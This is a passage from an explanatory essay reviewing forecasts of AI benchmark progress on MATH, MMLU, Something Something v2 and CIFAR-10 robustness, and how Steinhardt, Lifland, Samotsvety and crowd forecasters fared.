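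Something Something v2 is a collection of short videos in which people do simple things with everyday objects. For each video, a system has to choose the right description from 174 options, such as "putting something on top of something". The descriptions don't name the objects, so the system has to rely mainly on the movement, for example to tell whether a person is picking up a cup or only pretending to. The crowd's median forecast was 73.0%, 2.3 points below the actual record of 75.3%.

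The second test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. Ordinary image classifiers label nearly all of its test images correctly, but an attacker can often fool them with changes too small for a person to notice. In the usual version of the test, the attacker may change each pixel's colour values, which run from 0 to 255, by at most 8. The attacker searches for the combination of changes most likely to make the classifier mislabel the image.

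A classifier gets credit for an image only if it picks the correct category under every permitted change to the image. Researchers can't try every change, so they run a set of strong attacks. Robust accuracy is the percentage of images the classifier gets right under all of them. The crowd's median forecast was 70.4%, and the record was 66.6%. This was the only one of the four benchmarks on which the crowd's forecast was too high.

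The record seems not to have moved. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences against such attacks, lists a score of 66.6% for a model that DeepMind researchers published in March 2021, five months before the contest opened. If that was the record when participants entered their forecasts, the result was the lowest possible, and the crowd's error of 3.8 points was the entire gain it had forecast.

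Steinhardt describes both vision results as somewhat out in the tails of the crowd's distributions, but in regions to which it had given a reasonable amount of probability. Two of the four results were inside the 90% intervals, and two were outside. A well-calibrated crowd would see at least two misses in four about 5% of the time, if the questions were independent:

1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.05

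The benchmark results were not independent, since better language models could raise the scores on both MATH and MMLU, so the true figure is higher. The number of misses is weaker evidence against the crowd's forecasts than how far the MATH result fell outside its interval.

### Did a safety property lag behind?

In *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt noted that progress was faster than forecast on the three benchmarks of AI capabilities and slower than forecast on the one benchmark of robustness. He called this "somewhat worrying" because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly. Robustness counts as a safety property because people may deliberately try to make an AI system fail, for example to get banned material past an automatic filter. Other writers on AI risk have repeated the comparison, at least one of them warning that it is an isolated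 data point.

That warning is justified, because another explanation fits the four results at least as well. The crowd may have underestimated language models and been about right on vision. Both language benchmarks ended far above the forecasts. One vision benchmark ended slightly above its forecast and the other slightly below, both within the crowd's intervals. Something Something v2 is a capability benchmark, but its result resembles the robustness result much more than the MATH result. The contest cannot distinguish between the two explanations because its only safety benchmark was in vision.

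A year without a new record is also weak evidence of slow progress. If the contest had ended in November 2021, MATH and MMLU would have shown no progress either, so the lack of progress on robustness would not have stood out.

"Slower" here means slower than the crowd had forecast, and the crowd may just have been too optimistic about robustness. A fairer comparison between the benchmarks is the share of remaining errors that disappeared. Between August 2021 and June 2022, this share was about 47% on MATH, 36% on MMLU (starting from UnifiedQA's score), and apparently zero on robustness. Robustness did worst by this measure too, so Steinhardt's impression does not depend entirely on the crowd's expectations.

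Resistance to small changes in tiny photographs is a narrow example of a safety property, so it can't show whether safety properties in general lagged. DeepMind's two papers include results for a few others, though the contest had no forecasts for them. TruthfulQA, for example, tests whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions. Several earlier families of models had done worse on it as they grew. With no examples in the prompt, Gopher scored 29.5% and Chinchilla 43.6%, and Hoffmann and colleagues note that better learning from ordinary text can evidently improve truthfulness.

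Offensive language, which people might also count as a safety issue, did not improve along with capabilities in the same way. Hoffmann and colleagues had each model write 25,000 passages and used an automatic classifier to rate their toxicity from 0 to 1. The average was 0.081 for Gopher and 0.087 for Chinchilla, a negligible difference, although their MMLU scores were more than seven points apart. Rae and colleagues had found that larger models gave more toxic replies to toxic prompts but were also better at recognising toxic text.

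Later results on the benchmark Steinhardt used give his reading more support. Researchers raised the robustness record above 70% in early 2023, more than half a year after the date for which the crowd had forecast 70.4%, and above 73% in 2024. That is a gain of about seven points in three years, while the MATH record rose by more than 60 points between March 2021 and June 2023. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved slowly, so the flat year was not just an accident of the deadline. But this is a single benchmark, and we can't infer much from it about truthfulness or offensive language, where the evidence from the same period was mixed.

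## The same questions put to other forecasters, and the case against the format

Hypermind paid its participants little and gave them an inflexible entry form, which may have caused the crowd's forecasts to miss. If so, people who forecast the same benchmarks under better conditions should have done better. Steinhardt, the forecaster Eli Lifland and the forecasting team Samotsvety all left some record of their expectations before the 2022 results, and all of them expected slower progress on MATH than the crowd did.

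### What Steinhardt, Lifland and Samotsvety expected

Steinhardt never wrote down a figure for June 2022. The crowd's August 2021 forecasts were higher than he had expected on both MATH and MMLU, and the median of 52% on MATH for June 2025 surprised him most. His own estimate would have been very uncertain, but he was "not sure the top end of my range would have included 50%". He assumed the forecasters were right.

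None of the complaints about Hypermind apply to Steinhardt. He didn't have to use its form or compete for its prizes, and he knew MATH better than almost anyone. But his remarks give only a rough impression, and he wrote them after seeing the crowd's forecasts.

Lifland took part in the contest and published his forecasts in 2021. He has a strong record on several platforms, including first place on the overall leaderboard of INFER, a forecasting site for technology and geopolitics. He predicted slower progress than the crowd did on every question about the speed of progress, by a wide margin on MATH and a smaller one on MMLU. He also thought Steinhardt was deferring too much to a crowd that anyone could join. The crowd's forecasts were closer to the results than his on both MATH and MMLU.

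In *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt called Lifland a superforecaster and included a chart he thought showed Lifland's MATH forecast. The 50.3% result looked even more extreme on that chart than on the crowd's. Lifland replied in a comment that the chart was for a different question, but that the right one was "not really more flattering" and his MATH forecast was quite poor. He also said he doesn't claim to be a superforecaster, which is a trademark of the forecasting company Good Judgment, though he noted that some people now use the word for any generalist with a good record.

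Lifland's forecast is weak evidence about the platform, because he used the same entry form and competed for the same prizes as everyone else. It mainly shows that an experienced forecaster could do worse than the crowd.

Samotsvety's forecast is a better test. Steinhardt paid the team about $2,500, at a high hourly rate, to forecast the MATH score for 2026. He chose Samotsvety for its track record and its particular interest in AI. The team worked in Elicit, which let it draw any distribution. Minerva's 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of this forecast, so Samotsvety had given roughly a one in four chance that the 2026 record would be higher than that. Since a record can't fall, by the summer of 2022 the 2026 answer was certain to be in about the top quarter of the team's distribution.

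The team's median for 2026 must have been below 50.3%, while the Hypermind crowd's median for June 2025 was 52%, so the forecasters with better pay and a better tool expected slower progress than the crowd did.

Samotsvety made no forecast for 2022, so we can only guess how much Minerva's result would have surprised the team. If it had spread its 25% chance evenly over 2022 to 2026, about 5% would have fallen in 2022, putting Minerva's 50.3% near the team's 95th percentile for that year. Most people would put more of that chance in the later years, which would move the result further into the tail. Steinhardt presumed the same.

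The two comparisons also overlap. Lifland forecast with Samotsvety, which led the INFER team rankings for two seasons, so either may have influenced the other's forecast.

### The cap on the width of forecasts

On some questions, Hypermind limited the standard deviation (SD) of the distributions, which measures how widely they spread around their average. When Lifland published his forecasts, he wrote that he wanted to make all of them substantially wider. In his notes on MMLU he wrote, "Why is the max SD so low???" He could see no reason why the limits varied between questions, and he told readers to look mainly at his medians.

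Such a cap could have mattered on MMLU if it kept a forecast's standard deviation below about 6.3 points. The 95th percentile of a bell-shaped curve is 1.645 standard deviations above its median, so a participant who could enter only such a curve, centered on the crowd's median of 57.1%, would have needed a standard deviation of about 6.3 points to include the actual 67.5% in the 90% interval. That is a modest width for a forecast nine months ahead.

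On MATH, a bell curve with a median of 12.7% would have needed a standard deviation of almost 23 points to allow for a jump to 50%. A curve that wide puts about 40% of its probability below the existing record of 6.9%, even though the result could not be lower than the record. A forecaster who wanted to allow for the jump needed a lopsided curve or a mixture of two curves, and a higher cap alone would not have made either possible.

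Lifland's estimates from the summer of 2022 fit this. He gave a 40% chance that a more flexible format would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, and he thought the same might be true of the crowd's interval. His forecast for the 2022 MATH question was narrower than Hypermind allowed. He would probably have given more weight to high scores if he could have combined several curves, as forecasters can on Metaculus, but he was 90% sure that the actual score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

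These are one person's guesses about what he would have done, and he made them after he knew the results. They are more credible because they don't excuse him. He had complained about the cap in 2021 and could easily have blamed it for his MATH forecast.

His record on Metaculus also suggests that a better form would have helped only to a limited extent. When he reviewed his forecasts there in 2022, he found that too many results on numerical questions had landed in the extreme tails of his distributions. He wrote that his tails were "on average, not long enough", even though Metaculus lets forecasters add a wide, low-probability curve to a narrow one. He found no such problem with his very high or very low probabilities on yes-or-no questions.

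If the cap did cause the MMLU miss, only the MATH miss would count against the participants' judgement. Even well-calibrated forecasters miss at least one of four independent questions about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴), so the case against the crowd would rest entirely on the size of the MATH miss, which the cap explains least well.

The cap may have had a worse effect on the forecasts for later years. For June 2025, the crowd's range on MATH was about 40% to 60%, and Steinhardt warned at the time that the form might have made it too narrow. Few people who expect a score to rise from 7% to 52% in four years could predict it to within ten points. Lifland had a related complaint. He felt that one of the main skills the questions tested was drawing a continuous distribution around an extended trend.

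### Small prizes and private reasoning

The average payout of $80 per benchmark covered four dates, so it comes to about $20 a question. The 2022 questions paid even less. If Hypermind split the $3,000 for 2022 equally among the six questions, the MATH question had a pool of $500, or about $8 for each of the 60 to 70 participants Steinhardt reported. There may have been more participants, since Lifland placed 70th of 146 forecasters in the 2022 ranking. With 146, the average would have been below $4.

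An $8 payout gives forecasters little reason to spend an evening reading papers about language models, and even less to think hard about unlikely outcomes. Under a simple squared-error rule, a forecaster who ignores a one-in-ten possibility loses about 1% of her expected payment, which here would have been about eight cents.

But Samotsvety and Steinhardt had more reason to try and did no better. Samotsvety's fee was about five times the likely prize pool for the whole 2022 MATH question, and Steinhardt had a professional interest in the answer. Higher prizes alone seem unlikely to have moved the median from 12.7% to near 50%, though they might have led forecasters to think more about the tails. Samotsvety's result doesn't rule out that higher prizes would have helped, since the team forecast a different year and its hourly pay rewarded effort more directly than accuracy.

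The prizes also discouraged participants from sharing their reasoning. Because the pool was fixed, anyone who shared a good argument risked losing prize money to other participants. Lifland found very little discussion on the question pages, but he posted links to his own reasoning anyway. Steinhardt had also wished for more openness.

It is unclear which way more discussion would have moved the forecasts. Lifland, the participant who did explain his reasoning, expected a lower score, so anyone he persuaded would have moved further from the result. The participants who expected 52% by 2025 may have had better arguments, but Steinhardt did not know what they were. If the prizes did any harm here, it was probably by discouraging the optimists from sharing their reasoning.

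### The display of current scores

A participant in the contest later recalled that Hypermind plotted the current record next to each question. He thought this was generally useful but was willing to bet that it had pulled ill-informed forecasters towards that record. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate too close to a number seen beforehand.

The anchoring explanation is plausible for MATH, where the record was 6.9% and the forecast for the next summer was 12.7%. It fits the other results less well. On the robustness benchmark, the record apparently stayed at 66.6% all year and the crowd forecast 70.4%, so stronger anchoring would have improved the forecast. The crowd's median MATH forecast for 2025 was more than seven times the record at the time, so displaying that record can't have lowered the forecasts very much.

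Forecasters elsewhere also knew the current score. Steinhardt's group had published the 6.9% figure, and Samotsvety almost certainly looked it up before forecasting. Displaying the score on Hypermind's chart might explain a few points of the error on MATH, but people who had never seen the chart expected even slower progress.

### Did the participants know too little about AI?

Most forecasting contests at the time were about geopolitics, and Hypermind's participants may have had little experience with language models. The participant who suspected anchoring also thought Hypermind's forecasters were less informed than those in other AI contests. In July 2022 Steinhardt was inclined to defend them. They had beaten his own expectations, so they did not seem to lack any obvious skill an expert would have.

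He was more critical in a later online comment, written after the first results had come in. He guessed that the main effect of Open Philanthropy's funding was that he used Hypermind rather than Good Judgment. He thought it might be interesting to compare the two groups of forecasters, and warned against treating all superforecasters as alike. In retrospect, he wrote, the ones he got "seemed not super good at AI questions", unless they hadn't tried hard enough.

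The same comment contains the main evidence against blaming the pool. Steinhardt had also worked with some very good forecasters who specialised in AI, and their registered predictions showed that progress had surprised them too. He probably meant Samotsvety. Nobody seems to have put the contest's questions to Good Judgment's forecasters in the summer of 2021, so we don't know whether they would have done better.

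Sempere (2023) argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. This concern applies more to the contest's forecasts for 2025 than to those for 2022, which participants could check within ten months.

More knowledge of AI might also have made a forecaster less accurate. Hendrycks and colleagues knew MATH better than any participant, and they had published a careful argument that larger models would not solve it. That argument was the best reason to forecast a very low score, and a participant who had never read their paper would have missed it.

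### The claim about the median researcher

In *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt argued that the median machine-learning researcher would probably have been even more wrong than the crowd. He acknowledged that nobody had registered forecasts that could settle this. He reasoned that the crowd had expected faster progress than he did, and he believed that he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. He described himself as "somewhat more aggressive" than the median researcher, though some of his students thought he was much more so. The person who had called MATH pointless because it was too hard for current systems was further anecdotal evidence.

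The conclusion is plausible, but the second impression is weak evidence for it. Steinhardt was comparing general attitudes to AI progress, and someone can be optimistic about AI in general but pessimistic about competition mathematics. The people who build a hard benchmark may also be more impressed by its difficulty than their colleagues. A year later Steinhardt noted that the expert views he had been thinking of came from informal hallway conversations. He had come to think that researchers forecast better when they have to write down numbers and have something to gain from being right.

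The median researcher could not have done much worse than the crowd on the 2022 question, so the claim is only weak evidence in the crowd's favour. The lowest sensible median for June 2022 was the existing record of 6.9%, which would have missed the result by 43.4 percentage points, about six more than the crowd's miss of 37.6. The forecasts for 2025, where a pessimist and the crowd could differ by 45 points, were a much better test of who understood the benchmark.

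Steinhardt invited machine-learning researchers who wanted to defend their honour to register forecasts for the following year.

### What the history of other benchmarks suggested

All of these people could have started from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. The AI researcher Owain Evans proposed this in a comment on Steinhardt's post on the online forum LessWrong, suggesting a look at how scores on other benchmarks had changed after the papers that introduced them. His example was LAMBADA, on which the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

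Evans also argued that the evidence on MATH was thin, because researchers had tried only a few systems on it and all had scored very low. He added that progress in mathematics might come in unusually large jumps, since a model that masters elementary algebra can suddenly attempt many problems. He thought even a score of 80% had deserved more than a 5% chance. He noted that he was saying this with hindsight.

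*The LAMBADA dataset* (2016) introduced 10,022 passages from novels, each about 75 words long. A system has to guess the last word of each passage. In one passage, people are having breakfast, and the missing word is "coffee". The developers kept a passage only if two people in a row guessed the word after reading the whole passage and nobody guessed it from the last sentence alone.

The 7.3% came from picking a random capitalised word from the passage, not from a language model. This sometimes works because nearly half of the missing words are names. None of the language models the developers tested scored above 0.1%, partly because the developers had removed every passage on which any of four simple language models gave the right word more than a very small probability.

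Chu, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension*, reached 49% by changing the task so that their systems had to choose a word already in the passage. This made the problem far easier, because more than 80% of the missing words appear earlier in the passage. The first version of the paper is from October 2016 and the last from February 2017, so the jump took between four and eight months.

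LAMBADA and MATH both looked almost impossible because the first systems researchers tried were badly suited to them, and one team then gained more than 40 points with a better approach. But LAMBADA's developers had filtered out the items simple models could solve, while MATH was hard without any such filter, so a forecaster could fairly have given LAMBADA less weight.

She could certainly have known about it, since both papers were about five years old when the contest opened. More general evidence was also available. In April 2021, *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) charted how quickly AI systems had caught up with people on popular benchmarks, which had taken decades on older ones and only a few years on newer ones. It also noted that GLUE's creators had considered the benchmark beyond the methods of their time, but systems mastered it within a year.

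But the same paper contains a counterexample, ANLI, which tests whether a system can judge if one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Its developers asked people to write examples that would fool existing models. The best systems could not get above 50% on its two later rounds, where guessing gives about 33%, and GPT-3 scored barely above chance. A forecaster who had thought of ANLI instead of LAMBADA would have expected MATH to stay difficult.

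A few memorable examples therefore can't provide a base rate, and Evans wanted someone to plot data from many benchmarks. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues had already done something close to this in March 2022, in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. They sorted 1,079 histories of record scores in language and vision by their shape. Of these, 460 looked most like steady growth, 378 like an early rise followed by a plateau, and 241, or 22%, like a long flat stretch followed by a burst.

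The paper came out about six months after entries closed, although much of the underlying data was already public on the website Papers With Code. A participant could have done a rougher version of the analysis, but that would have been a lot of work for an average payout of $8.

The 22% is also not the chance of a burst in any particular year. Ott and colleagues included only histories with at least five record scores over at least a year, and MATH had too few record scores in 2021 to qualify. About half of the 3,765 benchmarks in their collection had results from fewer than three points in time. Researchers may have ignored many of these, and a benchmark nobody works on will not have a burst. Any base rate from the benchmarks that qualified is therefore probably too high for a new one.

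Lifland accepted the criticism anyway. In his review of his forecasts, he wrote that he had given too little weight to how quickly scores on new language benchmarks tend to rise, and to the easy improvements researchers were likely to find after GPT-3 drew so many of them to language models.

Even a low base rate for sudden jumps would have changed the forecast. Suppose a forecaster in August 2021 thought that one new benchmark in ten has a jump like LAMBADA's in its second year, and that half of such jumps would take MATH above 50%. She would have given a 5% probability to a score above 50%, so her 95th percentile would have been about 50%, almost exactly the actual result.

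## June 2023: new forecasts after the miss

On 17 July 2022, after the first results, Steinhardt published his own probability distributions for the MATH and MMLU records on 30 June 2023, along with his reasoning. Both results fell well within his ranges. The Hypermind forecasters also revised their forecasts that summer. They did fairly well on MATH, but their median forecast for MMLU was further off than the year before.

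Steinhardt's research group made the forecasts in a one-hour meeting. They listed considerations, looked up facts and made initial forecasts, then discussed and revised them. Steinhardt recommended the exercise to other groups, and later that year he discussed his predictions with researchers on AI and mathematics in his talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022). He admitted that it was "a bit sketchy" to forecast a question he would also judge.

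### How he forecast MATH

Steinhardt began by listing ways to improve on Minerva, the Google model that had scored 50.3%, and estimating how many percentage points each would add.

The largest possible gain was from choosing the final answer better. The 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva chose its answers by majority vote and got 43.4% of the problems right. But for at least 68% of the problems, at least one of its 256 attempts was a correct solution, so always picking a correct attempt when there was one would have added about 25 points. Steinhardt could easily imagine a gain of 8 points.

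He expected about 5 points from more training on mathematical text, because Minerva had not gone through its whole collection once. Better chain-of-thought prompting might add 3 to 5 points, or possibly 10, and a larger model might add a couple more. He expected another 4 points if someone trained the underlying model with Chinchilla's better balance between model size and amount of text. That balance seemed to help about as much as making the model four times larger, and Minerva had gained 7 points when it became 8.7 times larger. If every doubling adds the same amount, the gain is 7 × log 4 / log 8.7, or about 4.5 points.

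Together these gains come to about 23 points. Steinhardt's median forecast was a gain of 21 points, to 71%, assuming a large organisation decided to work on the problem. Adding the gains is crude because they overlap. If a larger model already answers a question reliably, a better voting method can't improve the score on it.

Steinhardt also looked at Minerva's mistakes. About 30% seemed to be calculation errors, so fixing these would add 15 points. A calculator had added only 4 points to PaLM's score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. A verifier, a model trained to judge solutions, had added 20 points to GPT-3's score on the same set. He doubted that a good verifier would be easy to build for MATH, where the problems are more varied.

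Next he extrapolated the record itself, which had risen from 6.9% in early March 2021 to 50.3% at the end of June 2022. He put the pace at 2.9 points a month, which would lead to 85.1% after another year. The interval was nearly 16 months, but he seems to have divided by 15. The correct pace was about 2.7 points a month, which would have given 83%. A bigger problem than this slip was that the line had only two points, and all the progress between them came from one paper.

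Progress on other benchmarks, including those that Kiela and colleagues had charted, often slowed after a large early gain. Steinhardt guessed that MATH would advance at 60% of its earlier pace, which again gave him a forecast of 71%.

Finally, he estimated the chance that nobody would publish anything better. He counted six papers published since the start of 2019 on language models that had set records across many tasks, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers appear at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of a year without any is e^(−λ), or 18% at that rate. For papers aimed at mathematics, he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none.

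If the two kinds of paper were independent, the chance of getting neither would be 6%. If a lack of one kind always came with a lack of the other, it would be 18%. Steinhardt settled on a 12% chance of no significant progress. He also considered that the developers of a new model might not test it on MATH, or might not use all of Minerva's methods.

He combined the approaches by intuition into a median of 71%. Mixing his estimates for a serious attempt with a 12% chance of no progress, which pulls the median down, gives about 69%. He went a little higher because he had underestimated progress before and thought he should lean upwards.

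Steinhardt then looked at the forecasts on Metaculus, which had opened a question on the MATH record on 4 July. The median forecast there was already 74%, and he raised his own median to 73%. His final distribution gave a 10% chance that the record would be below 55% and a 10% chance that it would be above 90%.

### How he forecast MMLU

For MMLU he relied more on past progress, since more teams had tested models on it and the record had risen in smaller steps. He put the historical pace at 1.2 points a month, which matches the rise from GPT-3's few-shot score in July 2020 to Chinchilla's in March 2022. He assumed progress at 75% of that pace, or 10.8 points over the year.

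This gives 78.3% if the starting point is the record of 67.5%. Steinhardt wrote 85% because he started from 74.2%, a score no system had reached.

The 74.2% belonged to a hypothetical combination of two existing models. Minerva was much better than Chinchilla on MMLU's 19 scientific and mathematical subjects, where it scored 75.0% with majority voting and Chinchilla scored 54.9%. Those subjects are a third of the 57, so a model with Chinchilla's general knowledge and Minerva's science would gain a third of the difference:

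67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2

More than half of that gain depended on majority voting. Without it, Minerva scored 63.9% on those subjects, and the combination would have reached 70.5%.

Adding a full year of progress, at the historical pace of 1.2 points a month, to the hypothetical combination's 74.2% counts part of the improvement twice. That pace came from published records, which had risen because new models improved on old ones, as the combined model would. Steinhardt also thought there was only a 65% chance that anyone would build such a model within the year. There is still some reason to start from 74.2%, since published records had lagged behind what existing models could do.

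He got his other estimate, 79.2%, by adding 5 points to the 74.2% for further improvements. He chose a preliminary median of 83%, then lowered it to 82% to allow for an 18% chance of no new record-setting language model. With the extrapolation corrected to 78.3%, both estimates would have been near 79%, making about 79% the natural choice for the median.

The actual result was 86.4%, so the double counting brought his forecast closer to it. His assumption that progress would slow down was wrong on MMLU, where the record rose by 18.9 points over the year, about 30% faster than the historical pace. On MATH, he had assumed that progress would slow to 60% of the earlier pace, and the record rose by 19.3 points, or 59% of the corrected earlier pace.

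### The forecasts and the results

The table compares the median forecasts for June 2023 with the results. Steinhardt said only that the Metaculus crowd's MMLU forecast was very similar to his own; the 83% figure comes from a reader's later comment.

| Median forecast for 30 June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind crowd, 2021 | 21% | 63.4% |
| Hypermind crowd, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
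| Steinhardt, 17 July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus crowd, July 2022 | 74% | about 83% |
| **Result** | **69.6%** | **86.4%** |

The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither should have surprised him. His medians were off by 3.4 points on MATH and 4.4 on MMLU. The Metaculus crowd's medians were off by 4.4 and 3.4, so by this measure the two did equally well. In July 2022, the crowd's medians for the contest's later dates were 83% for 2024 and 88% for 2025 on MATH, and 88% and 93% on MMLU.

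The 2021 forecasts were out of date within a year, because Minerva and Chinchilla had already passed both of the crowd's medians for June 2023 when Hypermind reported the first results. The revised medians were much closer to the actual scores. On MATH, the crowd's distribution was narrower than Steinhardt's but still contained the result, and Steinhardt thought the crowd had done better than he had.

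On MMLU, however, the revised median was 13.9 points too low, compared with 10.4 points in 2022. The crowd expected the record to rise by 5 points from 67.5%, but it rose by almost four times as much. Steinhardt had said publicly in July that 72.5% seemed too low, given what a combination of Minerva and Chinchilla could score. Hypermind's participants had another four weeks to respond before forecasts closed on 14 August. Google's Flan-PaLM scored 75.2% in October 2022, passing the crowd's median within about two months of that date.

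A contest participant asked whether some of Hypermind's forecasts were left over from 2021. If many people had never updated, their old entries would have lowered the crowd's median. Those entries would have been most visible on MATH, where the 2021 median was 21%, but the crowd's later distribution there was narrow, with a median above 64%. Old entries may have contributed to the MMLU miss, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

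The limit on the width of forecasts, if it still applied, can't explain the low median either, though it could have affected the upper tail. A bell curve centered on 72.5% would have needed a standard deviation of about 8.4 points to put 86.4% at its 95th percentile.

### The MATH record

The record on MATH came from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The OpenAI researchers wanted to find the best way to train a verifier, not to set a record. They started from the base version of GPT-4, the large language model that the company had announced in March 2023.

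They first trained the model further on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, going through it twice for a total of about 3 billion tokens, while Minerva had trained on 26 billion. They then had the model solve MATH training problems and trained it on the solutions with correct final answers, so that it would put each step on a new line. They wrote that this second round of training was meant to teach the format and not any new skill.

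The model wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and majority voting over them gave 69.6%. This became the official record, although Lightman and colleagues used it only as a baseline for their verifiers.

Their best verifier did better. It was trained on about 800,000 labels from people paid to read the model's solutions and mark each step as right, wrong or neutral. One of the problems says that a fraction equals 2/5 and that its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and asks for the numerator. A correct solution starts with x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, simplifies this to 5x = 6x − 14, and gets 14. Suppose another solution starts the same way but doesn't double the 7, so it has 5x = 6x − 7 and gets 7. Its first step is right and its second is wrong, and the verifier learns from the labels to tell such steps apart.

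The trained verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. For example, a solution with three steps rated 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95 scores 0.90. If the last step were rated only 0.10, the score would fall to 0.095. The system submits the answer from the solution with the highest score.

Unlike a majority vote, the verifier can choose a correct answer that very few solutions reach, and it regularly did so on problems that the model solved in only a few per cent of its attempts. It scored 78.2%, 8.6 points above majority voting. Steinhardt had said he could easily imagine a better method than voting adding 8 points, although he doubted that the method would be a verifier.

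Both scores come from 500 problems, a tenth of the MATH test set. A score of 69.6% means 348 correct answers, with a standard error of about 2 points. The same system could easily have scored 68% or 72% on the full test set. On MATH, the errors of Steinhardt's median forecast and the Metaculus crowd's differed by only one point, so which forecast was closer could have depended on which problems happened to be selected.

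Lightman and colleagues also thought it likely that some MATH test problems were in GPT-4's original training data, because people discuss them online. They saw no clear signs that the model had memorised solutions, but could not rule it out. They also tested their methods on exams released after GPT-4's training data was collected. On 84 problems from the AMC 10 and AMC 12 competitions, majority voting scored 32.8% and the verifier 53.2%. These lower scores are consistent with some inflation of the MATH result but don't prove it, because MATH includes many easier problems and the newer test used only 100 solutions per problem.

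### Why 78.2% did not count

The contest's rules allowed any training that did not use the MATH test set. Lightman and colleagues had trained their verifier on 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems, because they were collecting many solutions per problem and feared it would overfit to a small set of problems. They tested it on the remaining 500, which they had chosen at random. Steinhardt therefore ruled out the verifier's score, but he accepted the majority-voting score from the same paper.

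The wording of the rule excludes the 78.2% score, but the verifier had not trained on any of the 500 problems used to test it. The extra training problems may have helped, since they came from the same sources as the test, but MATH already provides 7,500 training problems of the same kind, which anyone was free to use. A team that used only those would probably have reached a similar score.

The ruling also depends on the assumption that the model used to write the solutions had not trained on the 4,500 problems. Lightman and colleagues wrote that they had used "MATH training problems" to teach it the format, and Steinhardt evidently took this to mean the original 7,500 training problems.

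If the 78.2% had counted, it would have fallen at about the 64th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, so he would still have looked well calibrated. The Metaculus crowd would have been closer than he was on both questions. The Hypermind crowd would have lost the most. MATH was its one good result of the year, and its error there would have grown from 5.5 points to 14.1, about as large as its error on MMLU.

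The ruling may also have surprised some Metaculus forecasters. By the close of the 2023 question, the crowd had raised its median on MATH to 76.3%, with a 50% range from 70.7% to 79.5%. The result fell just below that range, and the crowd had been closer in July 2022. One plausible reason for the high median is that the paper had come out at the end of May and some forecasters expected its 78.2% to count.

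### The dispute over calculators and code

In August 2023, a reader of Steinhardt's follow-up post pointed out that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% on MATH with Code Interpreter, a tool that lets it write and run computer programs. The result was too late for the June 2023 deadline, but it raised a second question about the rules, which was whether such systems could count for the later dates.

One commenter, who had helped collect MATH's human results, said they could not. He pointed to a rule against calculators from early 2022, but it was in a comment under another Metaculus question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), which was not part of the contest. The contest's own question does not mention calculators or code.

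His case for a ban was that programs change what the problems test. For example, to count the positive whole numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or 7 but not both, a student has to see that she can add the number of multiples of 3 and of 7, then subtract the number of multiples of 21 twice. This gives 333 + 142 − 2 × 47 = 381. A program can check all 999 numbers. Answers in the AIME, the hardest of the competitions in MATH, are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program can often try every possible answer. The competitions ban calculators for this reason, and the six students in the MATH paper had worked by hand. He had no objection to tools on MMLU, because many of the exams behind it allow calculators.

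Another reader thought the distinction made little sense for a computer, because a language model runs on the same hardware as a calculator and part of its network could in principle learn to act as one. The commenter replied that the human brain also computes, and that exams which ban calculators still allow mental arithmetic.

Both sides have a point about what the benchmark should measure, but forecasters needed to know the rules. The published wording favours allowing tools, and a forecaster who had read only the question had no reason to expect a ban. Steinhardt's own forecast also supports this reading. He listed a calculator among the possible improvements on MATH and gave about a 50% chance that somebody would try one if a large company worked on mathematics that year, so he probably thought the rules allowed it.

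### GPT-4 on MMLU

The MMLU result needed no such ruling. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's score as 86.4% with five solved examples in the prompt. The best earlier scores were 70.7% for a model prompted this way without special tuning and 75.2%, by Flan-PaLM, for any model. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* copies the rule against training on MMLU data from Hypermind's question, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that GPT-4 broke it.

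Citing competition and safety, OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, the computing power it used or how it had put together the training text. Outsiders could therefore only guess where GPT-4's improvement came from, whereas they could roughly work this out for Gopher and Chinchilla.

OpenAI was in a better position to forecast than the public. Before training was complete, it predicted GPT-4's final average error on a collection of computer code by fitting the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c to smaller models, where C is the computing power used in training. The prediction was accurate, even though none of these models had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming tasks, but noted that some abilities remain hard to predict. Public forecasters did not have the smaller models or know how much computing power GPT-4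 used, so they could not use this method.

Some people outside OpenAI learned GPT-4's MMLU score early. The Hypermind participant who had asked about old forecasts later wrote that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew the score many months before the public did. In the discussion that followed, one reader argued that forecasting markets should welcome inside information. Another replied that people who have promised a company secrecy must not trade on what they know. As with Gopher in 2021, everyone else was forecasting without knowing a result that already existed.

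### Did the reasons hold up?

In 2023 Steinhardt went back to his list of possible improvements on MATH and estimated how much each had contributed. The table shows his estimates in percentage points.

| Source of improvement | Expected in July 2022 | Estimated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Better method than majority voting | 8, up to 25 | none that counted |
| More training on mathematical text | about 5 | −1 |
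| Better chain-of-thought | 3 to 5, up to 10 | 8 |
| Better balance of size and text | 4, if anyone did it | 4 |
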